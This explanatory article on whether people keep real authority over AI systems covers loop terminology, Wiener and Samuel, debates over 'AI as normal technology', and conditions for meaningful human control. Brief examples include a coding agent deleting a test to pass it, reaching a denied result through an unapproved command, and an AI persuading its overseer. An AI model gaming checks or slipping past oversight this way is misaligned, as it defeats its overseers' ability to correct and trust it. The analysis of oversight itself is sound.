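# Human-in-the-loop control of AI: whether people keep real decision authority over AI systems

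## What it means for a person to stay in charge of an AI system

Human-in-the-loop control means giving a person a role in the operation of an automated system so that they can use their judgement to stop or change what it does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that policymakers and the companies that build and use artificial intelligence (AI) have largely settled on this practice as their answer to the technology's risks. But the term is used whether the person decides a good deal or almost nothing, so the label alone does not show how much control they have.

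An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line (a window for typing commands to a computer). A coding agent uses such tools to write and repair software. For example, a programmer who maintains a web shop might type "the checkout test is failing, please fix it" to a coding agent. The agent opens a dozen files, edits two of them, and then proposes a command that would delete a folder named "cache" and rebuild it. The software pauses and shows the command with two buttons, approve and deny. Nothing runs until the programmer presses one of them.

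### Three places where people exercise authority

The button is the most visible part of the programmer's authority, but the programmer had already used some of that authority in writing the request. Instructions direct an AI system only as well as their specification allows, where specification means stating what the system should do precisely enough that doing it gives the wanted result. "Fix the failing test" is not precise enough, because an agent can make the failure go away by deleting the test.

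People also exercise authority by limiting the agent's environment, meaning the files, accounts, tools, data and people it can reach and affect. If the agent works on a copy of the project and has no password to the shop's live database, it cannot destroy a customer's order, even if the programmer words the request loosely and clicks carelessly. An employer or the tool's maker often sets these limits, so the person using the agent may have little say in them.

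People can also check an agent's outputs by reading a command before it runs, reading the changed code afterwards and running the tests again. The approval box is one of these checks. Checking can catch errors that a bad instruction let through, and tight limits reduce the damage from errors that checking misses, so instructions, limits and checks can to some extent replace one another. They can't do so fully, because a locked-down environment doesn't show whether the agent repaired the code or deleted a test, and reading code carefully doesn't recover a database that the agent has already wiped.

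### In, on and over the loop

With the approval box switched on, the programmer is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each decision or action before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches while the system acts by default, and can step in. The programmer would take this role by letting the agent run commands without asking and pressing stop when one looks wrong. A human over the loop sets goals and limits and reviews overall results, without supervising individual actions. In this role, the programmer would write down the goal, list the folders and commands the agent may use, cap its spending, and review the finished work in the morning.

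If the programmer goes to lunch, an agent with a human in the loop leaves the cache folder in place until somebody returns to approve the deletion. With a human on the loop, the agent deletes the folder because nobody is there to stop it. With a human over the loop, the programmer does not plan to watch, and the agent deletes the folder if the list of permitted commands allows deletion.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define being in or on the loop by what would happen without the person. A human is in the loop if the process can produce no decision without that human's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the human can prevent, modify or override them. They compare the human's action to a gate in the first case and a switch in the second. They have no separate category for a person over the loop. They divide being on the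 loop by its timing, and the programmer who went home falls under two of their headings: "anticipatory" control, which means setting constraints before the system operates, and "asynchronous" control, which means reviewing the logs later and correcting future behaviour. Neither can stop a command that is about to run. For Baum and Laux, control in advance also requires that the person can revise the limits after seeing how the system behaves, because limits that nobody can revisit are only a feature of the design.

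On this account, the labels apply to individual decisions and only loosely to whole systems. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes, but can only adjust the braking sensitivity beforehand. A coding agent that edits files freely but pauses before running commands mixes arrangements in the same way, so a company that says such a product has a human in the loop is describing only part of it.

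### Formal and effective authority

Someone who clicks "approve" on every decision without judging any of them still meets the definition of a human in the loop, because nothing would happen without the clicks. Baum and Laux use this case to show that a person can be a necessary part of the causal chain without having power over the decisions, and so without being an overseer (the person charged with watching, approving or correcting an AI system). They conclude that a well-prepared person on the loop who has the capacity, information and authority to intervene may give better protection than a perfunctory one in the loop.

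They see a further difficulty in asking one person to both take part in a process and oversee it. Someone whose action the process needs in order to run may lack the distance to judge it. This situation is routine with coding agents because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, the agent's user is also its overseer. A programmer who wants a test fixed quickly must also object to the way the agent fixes it, perhaps after so many approval requests that morning that fatigue has worn down their attention.

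Formal authority is the recorded right to decide or overrule, while effective authority is the ability to change the outcome, for one's own reasons, in the time available. The programmer in front of the approval box clearly has formal authority. One can test whether that authority is also effective by asking whether the outcome would have been different if the programmer had judged differently.

The question needs care, since a programmer who had judged differently would presumably have pressed the other button, so it helps to vary the facts. If the folder, despite its name, held the only copy of the shop's invoices, would the programmer have noticed and pressed deny? If the programmer would have approved the deletion anyway, they were not exercising judgement, and their authority was only formal. Authority can also fail when the programmer sees the danger and presses deny, because the agent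 may reach the same result with another command that needs no approval, or the warning may appear after the deletion has begun. The words "for reasons of one's own" matter as well, because a person who refused a tenth of all commands at random would change many outcomes without being in charge of them.

A person who always agrees with the system may still have authority over it. A programmer who approves two hundred sound commands out of two hundred may have read every one. The informative cases are those in which the system is wrong and the person could in principle have known it. In the experiments that most directly test effective authority, researchers therefore plant errors and count how many of those errors people stop.

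### Where the phrase comes from

Control engineers meant a literal loop, as in a thermostat or a remote-controlled robot, where a sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, an actuator acts, and the sensor measures again. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace the human's place in this loop to a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his co-workers, which adds a person who can monitor, operate or reprogram the machine. They think it may be one of the earliest drawings of its kind. Aviation researchers faced the problem that an autopilot could fly the aircraft while the crew lost track of what it was doing. One approach, which Billings described in 1991 as "management by consent", kept pilots at least partly aware by requiring their involvement.

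The debate on autonomous weapons used "in the loop" for systems that need human authorisation and "on the loop" for systems that a human can only interrupt. Baum and Laux note that this distinction bears directly on whether a use of force is lawful. In machine learning, the human in the loop can also be a worker who labels training images or corrects a model's outputs to improve the next version. That worker influences what the system learns but often has no say over what it later does. Baum and Laux complain that writers use the same term for this worker and for a manager who can overrule a hiring algorithm.

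Mitchell and colleagues argue that the user of an AI agent inherits all three roles and must prevent harm as a pilot does, authorise consequential actions as an officer does, and supply data for further training by approving or refusing actions. Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the metaphor. Among friends, they observe, being "in the loop" means receiving information, while a control loop carries instructions back to the machine, and readers of a company's brochure may confuse the two. They add that a deployed decision system, unlike a robot, has no control loop for a person to join. That objection applies better to a credit score than to a coding agent, which runs a command, reads the result and acts again. For both kinds of system, it is useful to follow their advice and ask what effect the "human in the loop" has and what evidence there is for it.

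### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

The dispute over whether people can stay in charge of learning machines is nearly as old as the machines. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), addressed it in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published a version the following May. In that paper, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against a popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that its makers can therefore interfere with it whenever they like.

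Wiener granted that people can eventually understand any machine they build. But machines act much faster than people over a limited range of tasks, so people may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished. Their criticism then comes too late to be useful. This can happen even if the machine is no cleverer than its makers.

Wiener, writing sixty-odd years before coding agents, thought learning made matters worse, and he used checkers as his example. The simplest game-playing program gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews its past games and changes the weights to fit the ones it won. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of play, such programs could clearly beat the people who had programmed them, and the designer no longer had an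 effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reached its moves. He compared such a designer to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are. An overseer who has a working stop button but no idea when to press it is in the same position, with formal authority but not effective authority.

Wiener also concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to make sure beforehand that the goal they have given it is the one they actually want, and not a "colorful imitation" of it. For example, a bottle factory programmed to maximise output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that it should have stopped.

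Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the company's checkers program, replied. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* says the program began beating him quite early on. Yet in *Science* of 16 September 1960, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he still insisted that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to show are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer specified. In his view, anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

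Samuel did not change his mind after calling the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962). In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) judged the later fears "largely unjustified", but conceded that computers had far exceeded the limits on which Wiener had based a calmer opinion in 1952.

Samuel and Wiener were largely answering different questions. Samuel asked where a machine's purposes come from, while Wiener asked whether people can correct the machine in time. The bottle factory does exactly what its programmer put in, which is consistent with everything in Samuel's passage, yet its owner can still lose it. So Samuel could be right about the origin of a machine's intentions without anybody keeping effective authority over what it does.

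Learned systems also weaken Samuel's argument on its own terms. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data, not from rules that someone wrote line by line. The early checkers programs were only partly learned, since people chose the list of factors and the program found the weights. A present-day language model has billions of weights, and nobody decided beforehand what any of them should stand for. When the coding agent chooses to delete the cache folder, it derives this step from the programmer's request, much as Samuel described, but no longer by rules that a programmer specified. Mitchell and colleagues note that such systems show capabilities nobody programmed or anticipated, and that people value agents precisely because they work without step-by-step instructions. Alan Turing anticipated this in 1950. The essay *Turing* (2014) reports that he thought it impractical to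 teach a machine in a way that let the teacher follow every internal step.

Part of Samuel's argument still holds. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) stresses that people still design the system and, to a varying extent, the data it learns from. It makes this point against accounts that make machine learning sound more independent than it is. Human choices are therefore among the causes of everything a learned system does. But Samuel's argument also requires that somebody told the machine how to proceed, and with a learned system there may be no such person. Wiener's argument never depended on whether the machine has a will.

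### Three views

Some people share Samuel's confidence and hold that useful AI will keep needing people to instruct, limit and check it. Others share Wiener's worry about time and information, and hold that human authority is real only under demanding conditions, which many existing arrangements fail to meet. A third, more radical view is that machines may come to produce most wealth without human direction. Wiener pointed towards this view in a 1949 draft for the *New York Times*, quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, in which he foresaw factories almost without employees. The three views differ on questions that evidence can at least partly answer: how much people still direct the AI they use, whether a person who approves each action catches the dangerous ones, whether experts still decide for themselves once they work with AI, whether limits set in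 advance can replace constant attention, whether a legal duty to involve a person gives that person real power, and whether ownership and votes would keep people in command in an economy that no longer needs human work.

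## The view that useful AI will keep needing human direction

Arvind Narayanan, who leads a team at Princeton University that evaluates AI agents, and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest recent case that people will keep directing the AI they use. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Though they call AI "normal", they expect it to transform work, but they think this will take decades because firms, habits and laws change more slowly than models do. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that follows its own course.

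"AI as Normal Technology" presents AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of. It offers this view as a description of present AI, a prediction about its future and a recommendation. The prediction and the recommendation need to be kept separate, because people may fail to stay in control even if they can and should.

### Power and the right comparison

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that control depends on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence. They attribute human power to knowledge and tools, since human biology has hardly changed since prehistory. People who argue that humans will lose control often rank mice, chimpanzees and humans by intelligence and place future AI far above them all. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species on a single scale.

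Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control as the end of a chain in which AI becomes more capable, capability brings power, and power puts AI beyond human control. They say that people who fear superintelligence doubt anyone can break the link between capability and power. Those people therefore work on alignment, which here means training powerful systems not to act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they want engineers and institutions to stop capable systems from gaining much power instead.

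They therefore argue that AI working alone should be compared with people who use AI, not with people working unaided, because a better model is also a better tool. They concede that the human partner sometimes adds nothing, and that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine. But they attribute this to speed, which they think is decisive in few real-world tasks. Where speed does matter, as in a nuclear reactor, engineers automate only the part that must be fast, and operators stay in charge of the whole.

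*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a rebuttal, calls the comparison "true by construction" because it credits every improvement in AI to the human side. The paper uses the history of chess as a warning. After Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted "centaur" teams of a human and a computer, and he maintained until at least 2017 that they beat the strongest computer playing alone. According to the paper, the human had become useless by about 2013. Speed does not explain every human defeat either. In predicting protein structures, people levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy, while the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent.

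The objection is right that a person who accepts every move the machine suggests does exactly as well as the machine but has no effective authority over the game. The claim that "people with AI are a match for AI" could therefore remain true even if people decided nothing.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) answers a similar criticism from Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives within a few years. Alexander had argued that evolution gave people no reason to be anywhere near the best possible forecasters. The guide replies that ability was never meant in the biological sense, and that progress in AI can raise the performance of both sides. This clears up a misunderstanding but doesn't resolve the chess case. Narayanan put the claim better in a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026),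 which describes a race between people augmented by AI and AI systems acting alone. He thinks people can make sure they win. This version is at least an empirical claim, since people could lose the race.

### Saying what is wanted

On this view, if machines do most of the work, much of what is left for people is specification. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that anyone who has outsourced the development of a product knows that stating unambiguously what one wants is a surprisingly big part of the effort. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), they describe knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which people decide what to make, make it, then test the result and answer for it. AI has reduced the work in the middle layer, but they argue that the outer layers are harder to reduce, for reasons that better models won't remove. Deciding means weighing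 users' needs, the market, the organisation's priorities and sometimes the law, and delivering requires a team that is accountable.

The best evidence for this view is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Coding agents increased the lines of code written eightfold, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Something other than typing was clearly limiting releases, but it may not all have been human judgement. Eight times as much code also takes longer to test, and a later model might do that testing.

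People had difficulty telling each other what they wanted before AI existed. In *Software Engineering is dead (again)*, the blogger fffej recalls sending a colleague a one-line request to put a case study on the web. The colleague published the email itself as a downloadable file.

A business request can leave out what an AI agent needs to choose between plans, and a person then has to supply it. Suppose the manager of a meal-kit company tells an agent to "cut cancellations this quarter". The company has 10,000 subscribers who pay £30 a month, and 500 of them cancel every month. The agent can edit the website, read customer records and spend a budget. It might remove the cancel button, so that customers have to phone to leave. It might offer three months at half price to everyone who starts to cancel. Or it might read the complaints, find that many of the customers who leave live in a district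 where boxes arrive late, and switch that district to a more expensive courier. Say that each plan would reduce cancellations to 300 a month. The plans are then equally good by the only measure in the request, and more skill in carrying them out would not help the agent choose between them.

For the company they are very different. The telephone line costs almost nothing, but it stops people from leaving when they want to, which may be illegal. The discount costs £45 for every subscriber who takes it, and other subscribers learn to threaten to leave. The courier is an ongoing expense that may not pay for itself before the quarter ends.

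So the manager also has to tell the agent that leaving must stay as easy as joining, that a customer kept at a loss doesn't count as kept, and how much profit the company would give up now for subscribers who are still there next year. The agent can then discard the telephone line, limit or drop the discount, and work out whether the courier is affordable. The manager probably already knew that customers should be free to leave, but didn't think to mention it. Nobody in the company may have considered the trade-off between this quarter's profit and next year's subscribers until they saw the plans side by side.

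### Whether better models will need less telling

A good agent would not need to be told all of this. It could look up the law on cancellations, read the company's policies and infer from old board minutes that the directors dislike discounts, so the need for specification surely shrinks as models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that people will delegate more kinds of decision over time, but they argue in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that this won't leave people with less to decide. Once every firm can hand a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives any firm an advantage, and people turn to decisions that AI can't yet make. They see no limit to this process because software keeps growing more complex.

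They also draw on Fred Brooks, who argued forty years ago in *No Silver Bullet* that some of the difficulty of software is accidental, caused by things like clumsy programming languages, and some is essential, because working out the correct behaviour is hard in itself. Better tools reduce only the accidental part. In *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Kling (2026) quotes an interview in which Narayanan says that AI will do any task people can specify precisely, and people will keep the rest, including figuring out what to do next. He thinks people are very unlikely to leave those tasks to AI, because of "unknown unknowns".

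The fact that people move up to harder decisions does not show that a model couldn't make those decisions too. If the meal-kit manager asks the agent how much profit to sacrifice, the agent will name a figure and give reasons, and the figure may be better than the manager's own. But the agent can't infer a preference that the company has not yet formed, so it would be making the choice in the company's place.

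The argument from specification is therefore strongest as an argument about authority. People who want an outcome to reflect their own reasons have to supply those reasons, however well a machine could guess them. They must do this to stay in charge, but the argument doesn't show that they will. A busy manager may be content with whatever the agent picks, and finding out how often that happens requires usage data.

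### Supervision as ordinary work

Narayanan and Kapoor, leading defenders of human direction, treat requiring human approval for every AI action as one extreme and leaving safety entirely to the AI's own training as the other. They argue that approving every action loses most of the benefit of automation, so in most settings either the reviewer starts approving actions without scrutiny or the firm loses to a competitor with a less safe product. They prefer approaches between these extremes, such as audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, and older engineering methods like narrow permissions, fail-safes and reversible actions.

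Running all this takes work, and they predict that it will make up a growing share of human jobs. They cite factories as a precedent. Most jobs were manual labour before the Industrial Revolution. As machines took over manual tasks, people developed ways to operate and monitor the machines. Factory staff now watch assembly lines, program robots, manage quality checks and deal with breakdowns, as well as doing some tasks that machines still can't. In their later writing, they compare the human role to that of a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

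They take a second comparison from Karen Levy's writing on truck drivers. Besides driving, truckers keep refrigerated food at the right temperature, secure loads, inspect the truck twice a day, make repairs, guard valuable goods, talk to customers and sometimes spend hours edging towards a loading bay. A system that drives on the highway takes over only part of the job.

The factory is a better comparison than Levy's truckers. It shows that supervising machines can grow into an occupation, though not how many people that occupation will need. The truckers show that automation reaches some tasks in a job much later than others. Levy expects machines to take over some of those later tasks eventually, and a driver who straps down a load in the meantime is not directing an AI system.

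Narayanan and Kapoor argue that firms will pay for supervision because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. Narayanan's team has since tried to measure part of this by separating reliability from accuracy. An agent that scores 70 per cent on a test may succeed at the same 70 per cent of tasks every time, or it may have a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task. A company can safely give the first agent the tasks it always gets right, but the second needs supervision on every task. The team assessed how consistent agents were, how well they coped with small changes in their surroundings, whether they could tell that they had failed, and whether people could recover from the failure. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan reports that across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by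 only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that, for now, automated general-purpose agents should not be used for high-stakes work.

That is decent evidence that weakly supervised agents were still a commercial risk in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about the long run. Narayanan himself hopes that reliability will improve and make automation easier.

### Who pays when control is weak

The business argument also assumes that a firm that skimps on control bears the consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this was not true in some industries. Meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies once competed by neglecting safety, because workers and customers bore the harm and could not easily judge the danger beforehand. Regulation ended this by making companies pay for the harm.

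The essay presents self-driving cars as an encouraging case. Waymo has been cautious and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and when the essay was written it was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The essay attributes these outcomes partly to safety. But it was regulators who revoked Cruise's licence, so the case shows a market working under the threat of losing a licence.

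The two authors give social media as a discouraging example. The algorithms that choose what users see are a form of AI, critics blame them for many social ills, and competition from TikTok pushed rival companies to rely on them more heavily. They concede that market forces were arguably not enough and that regulators were slow. They stress that harm from social media is harder to attribute than harm from cars. When a car hits someone, everybody knows which product failed, whereas researchers still dispute what a news feed does to its readers. The authors expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. On their evidence, the market punishes weak control where harm is quick, visible and easy to trace to a company, and elsewhere the law has to do so.

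Software may fall on the wrong side of that line, because a careless developer can pass the harm on to others. A program with a security hole works well on the day of its release, and its users suffer when somebody breaks in. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* cites SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions volunteered by open-source developers. Changes from "vibe coding", in which the user lets the agent write all the code and doesn't review it, introduced vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of human work. Narayanan and Kapoor use the figure to distinguish vibe coding from the careful supervision that they say most engineers practise, and they warn that the volunteers may be unrepresentative.

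*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI companies are racing one another and that a company that tolerates errors may move faster. Some of their staff believe the world is safest if a careful company reaches superintelligence first, so even concern for safety can become a reason to hurry. A single failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to those who think supervision will prove too expensive by arguing that agents that delete a company's database make the news because such carelessness is rare, and that other engineers learn to be careful from each story. But people notice a deleted database, while they may not notice a leaked record or an unfair refusal of credit, so the news is a poor guide to how often those happen. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this difficulty and call the lack of data on poorly supervised AI in high-stakes work one of the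 most critical gaps.

The prediction that useful AI will keep needing human direction can't ensure that people stay in control, so proponents also recommend deliberate action rather than relying on the market. Narayanan says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that a future in which AI owns and runs companies would already be dystopian, whether or not the AI was aligned, and that preventing it will take policy, politics and hard work. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), a joint statement by Kapoor and several others, some of whom wrote *AI 2027*, likewise calls for preventing AI from controlling critical systems autonomously.

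Narayanan and Kapoor openly leave military AI out of their argument, saying that it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This is a large exclusion, because an army may gain from acting faster than its officers can follow, and the people its errors kill are not its customers.

### Two predictions about what AI will not do better

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* acknowledges in a footnote that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, meaning that they design their own successors. Its authors have also made two predictions that can be tested sooner. They wrote in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest.

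They argued that much of the error in forecasting is irreducible because world events are partly random, and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone could know in advance. At that time, people were well ahead of the models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* used the Brier score to compare models with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better, and always answering "50 per cent" scores 0.25. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101.

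In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Many systems probably do better than superforecasters on questions generated automatically from data series, such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict. On questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which more often call for judgement about one-off events, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast for the first time.

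Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the machines are being compared with a fixed past result. The institute had listed this caveat itself and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) raises a more technical objection to the market questions, for which forecasters receive the current market price. None of the 527 human and machine forecasters reliably beat that price, so a program that merely copied it would have looked very good.

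Contests between people and bots support the same conclusion as the benchmark. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a match between ten professional Metaculus forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance, compared with 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Individual people still took the top four places. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots, bots stood first, fourth and fifth on 20 August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, and a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best people. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judged that AI equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions. He thought it still unsettled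 how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash.

The prediction still holds as worded, because the bots have only come close to matching people on world events, and their clear wins are on data series rather than geopolitics. But small further gains could disprove it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about irreducible error, the bots' scores on world events should now level off near those of well-equipped human teams. If the bots' scores keep improving while the people's do not, Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about where the limit lies. Even if the bots only match people, a person who supervises such a system can no longer assume that they can predict the results of its plans better than it can.

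Persuasion bears on control more directly, because an overseer is no safeguard if the system can win them over. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion is already failing too. It cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates, and several suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. But people in the debates had nothing to lose by changing their opinions. The deaths are serious evidence that chatbots can do harm, but they offer no comparison with what a trained human manipulator could do, so neither kind of evidence tests the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had already complained that people in existing tests stood to lose nothing, or at most a £20 bonus that went to charity. A proper test would compare a model with skilled human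 persuaders, using listeners who had something serious to lose, and it is hard to see how anyone could run that ethically.

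## The view that human authority is real only under certain conditions

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to go on instructing, limiting and checking AI systems. Some philosophers, psychologists and lawyers agree that people can stay in charge of AI, but they think this takes more than an official role and the power to approve decisions. They ask what has to be true of the people, their tools and their workplaces before checking amounts to control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that reviewers need evidence they can use, enough time to weigh it, permission to step in and some way to change what happens. Without these, their approval is mostly a formality. Other writers have worked out fuller accounts, and they disagree about whether anyone needs to be watching when a machine acts.

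### Four conditions on the overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They reason that a person can reliably prevent a harm only if some available action would prevent it (causal power) and the person knows this (epistemic access), is able to carry the action out (self-control), and wants to (fitting intentions). They define an effective overseer as someone who meets all four conditions.

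Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Suppose a supervisor sees a colleague lean into the path of a factory robot and presses the stop button, but the button doesn't work. The robot injures the colleague even though the supervisor was alert, understood the danger and did the right thing. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a "pseudo-option", and they say the same of an overseer's options in a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. An option that is merely unattractive, such as halting a whole production line, is still a real option.

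Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would lead to. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses a case from earlier work by Baum and colleagues in which the decision-maker lacks this access. Herbert, a hiring executive, has the final say on every appointment. An accredited system advises him to reject an applicant called April, and gives no reasons. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds for believing that it isn't. He follows the advice, and the company discriminates against April even though he could have stopped it.

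An overseer has self-control if they can decide on any of the actions open to them and then carry it out. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who monitors a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. When a car needs help, the screen shows it and the controls work, but the watcher doesn't respond. This example isolates its condition less well than the others, because a watcher whose mind has wandered also no longer knows what the cars are doing, and so has lost epistemic access. An overseer who reads the warning, knows which button to press and freezes would be a clearer example of lacking only self-control.

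An overseer's intentions are fitting when they suit the role. A racist who oversees a university's admissions system may understand it perfectly and have full power to change its rankings. If he uses that power to lower applicants of colour whom the system ranked highly, the university would have been better off without an overseer. In a much milder case, a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates but also correct unfairness in the ranking may hesitate to add people who look weaker on paper.

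Causal power, epistemic access and self-control make a person's authority effective, while fitting intentions determine whether they use it to reduce risk. A racist who changes outcomes for his own reasons therefore still has effective authority. A company that wants safety needs all four conditions to be met, but the first three are enough to establish whether a human or a machine is deciding.

Sterz and colleagues also define moral responsibility by those three conditions, which gives them the formula "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". It follows that if a reviewer could not have known that a recommendation was wrong, the employer cannot fairly blame the reviewer for accepting it, or claim that the reviewer was a safeguard against that error.

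Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words like "sufficient" and "fitting" vague in their definitions, because a stop button may be enough for one machine and useless for another. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and call a person effective when that person's oversight is effective enough for the setting. They don't say how much is enough, so two people could accept the whole account and still disagree about whether oversight in a given office is effective.

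### Tracking and tracing

Sterz and colleagues set conditions for a person, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set them for the whole arrangement of machines, people and rules. They were responding to the debate on autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and many governments had agreed that force must stay under "meaningful human control" but had no detailed theory of what that meant. They argue that having a human in the loop is not enough. A soldier who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is in the loop but has very little control.

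Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in need across the street and know they ought to help, but be unable to go out. Their decision process does not respond well enough to a reason they fully accept. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to processes that run partly through machines, and arrive at two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

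Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which uses conditionals about what would happen if things were different. For example, a targeting system tracks the presence of children at a target only if it would register children if they were there and would not register any if they weren't. Good results so far do not show that a system meets this requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and so would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

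The reasons a machine responds to can be those of someone other than its user. A self-driving car should follow the traffic rules that the public authority has set, even if its passenger disagrees with them. The reasons can also be bad. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and uses it for an unlawful attack, the weapon is responding to the commander's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as meaningful human control and consider the commander culpable.

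Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who can understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. This person may have acted long before the harm. Drunk drivers are responsible for crashes they were too drunk to avoid, because they chose to drink. Similarly, van den Hoven argues that pilots should check before take-off, or have others check, whether the cockpit systems will let them do their duty in an emergency. Designers have a duty to give pilots a system they can check.

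The tracing condition requires the same person to understand both what a system can do and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits exactly but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. None of them satisfies the condition, although all of them mean well. An organisation can't fix this by naming a responsible person afterwards. Kozlovski argues that, in the case of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, designating the safety driver as the responsible person would not achieve tracing unless the driver's training and the car's design made it possible to act on that responsibility.

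The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same vehicle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if planners give it its own lane. A shuttle bus on such a lane might have an engineer who knows its limits and answers for it, and an attendant on board who has no brake. The shuttle could satisfy both tracking and tracing. But the attendant lacks causal power and so does not meet all four conditions, and a company that advertised the attendant as its human oversight would mislead its passengers. Whether the shuttle has an effective overseer depends on whether the engineer's work on the lane and the software counts as oversight.

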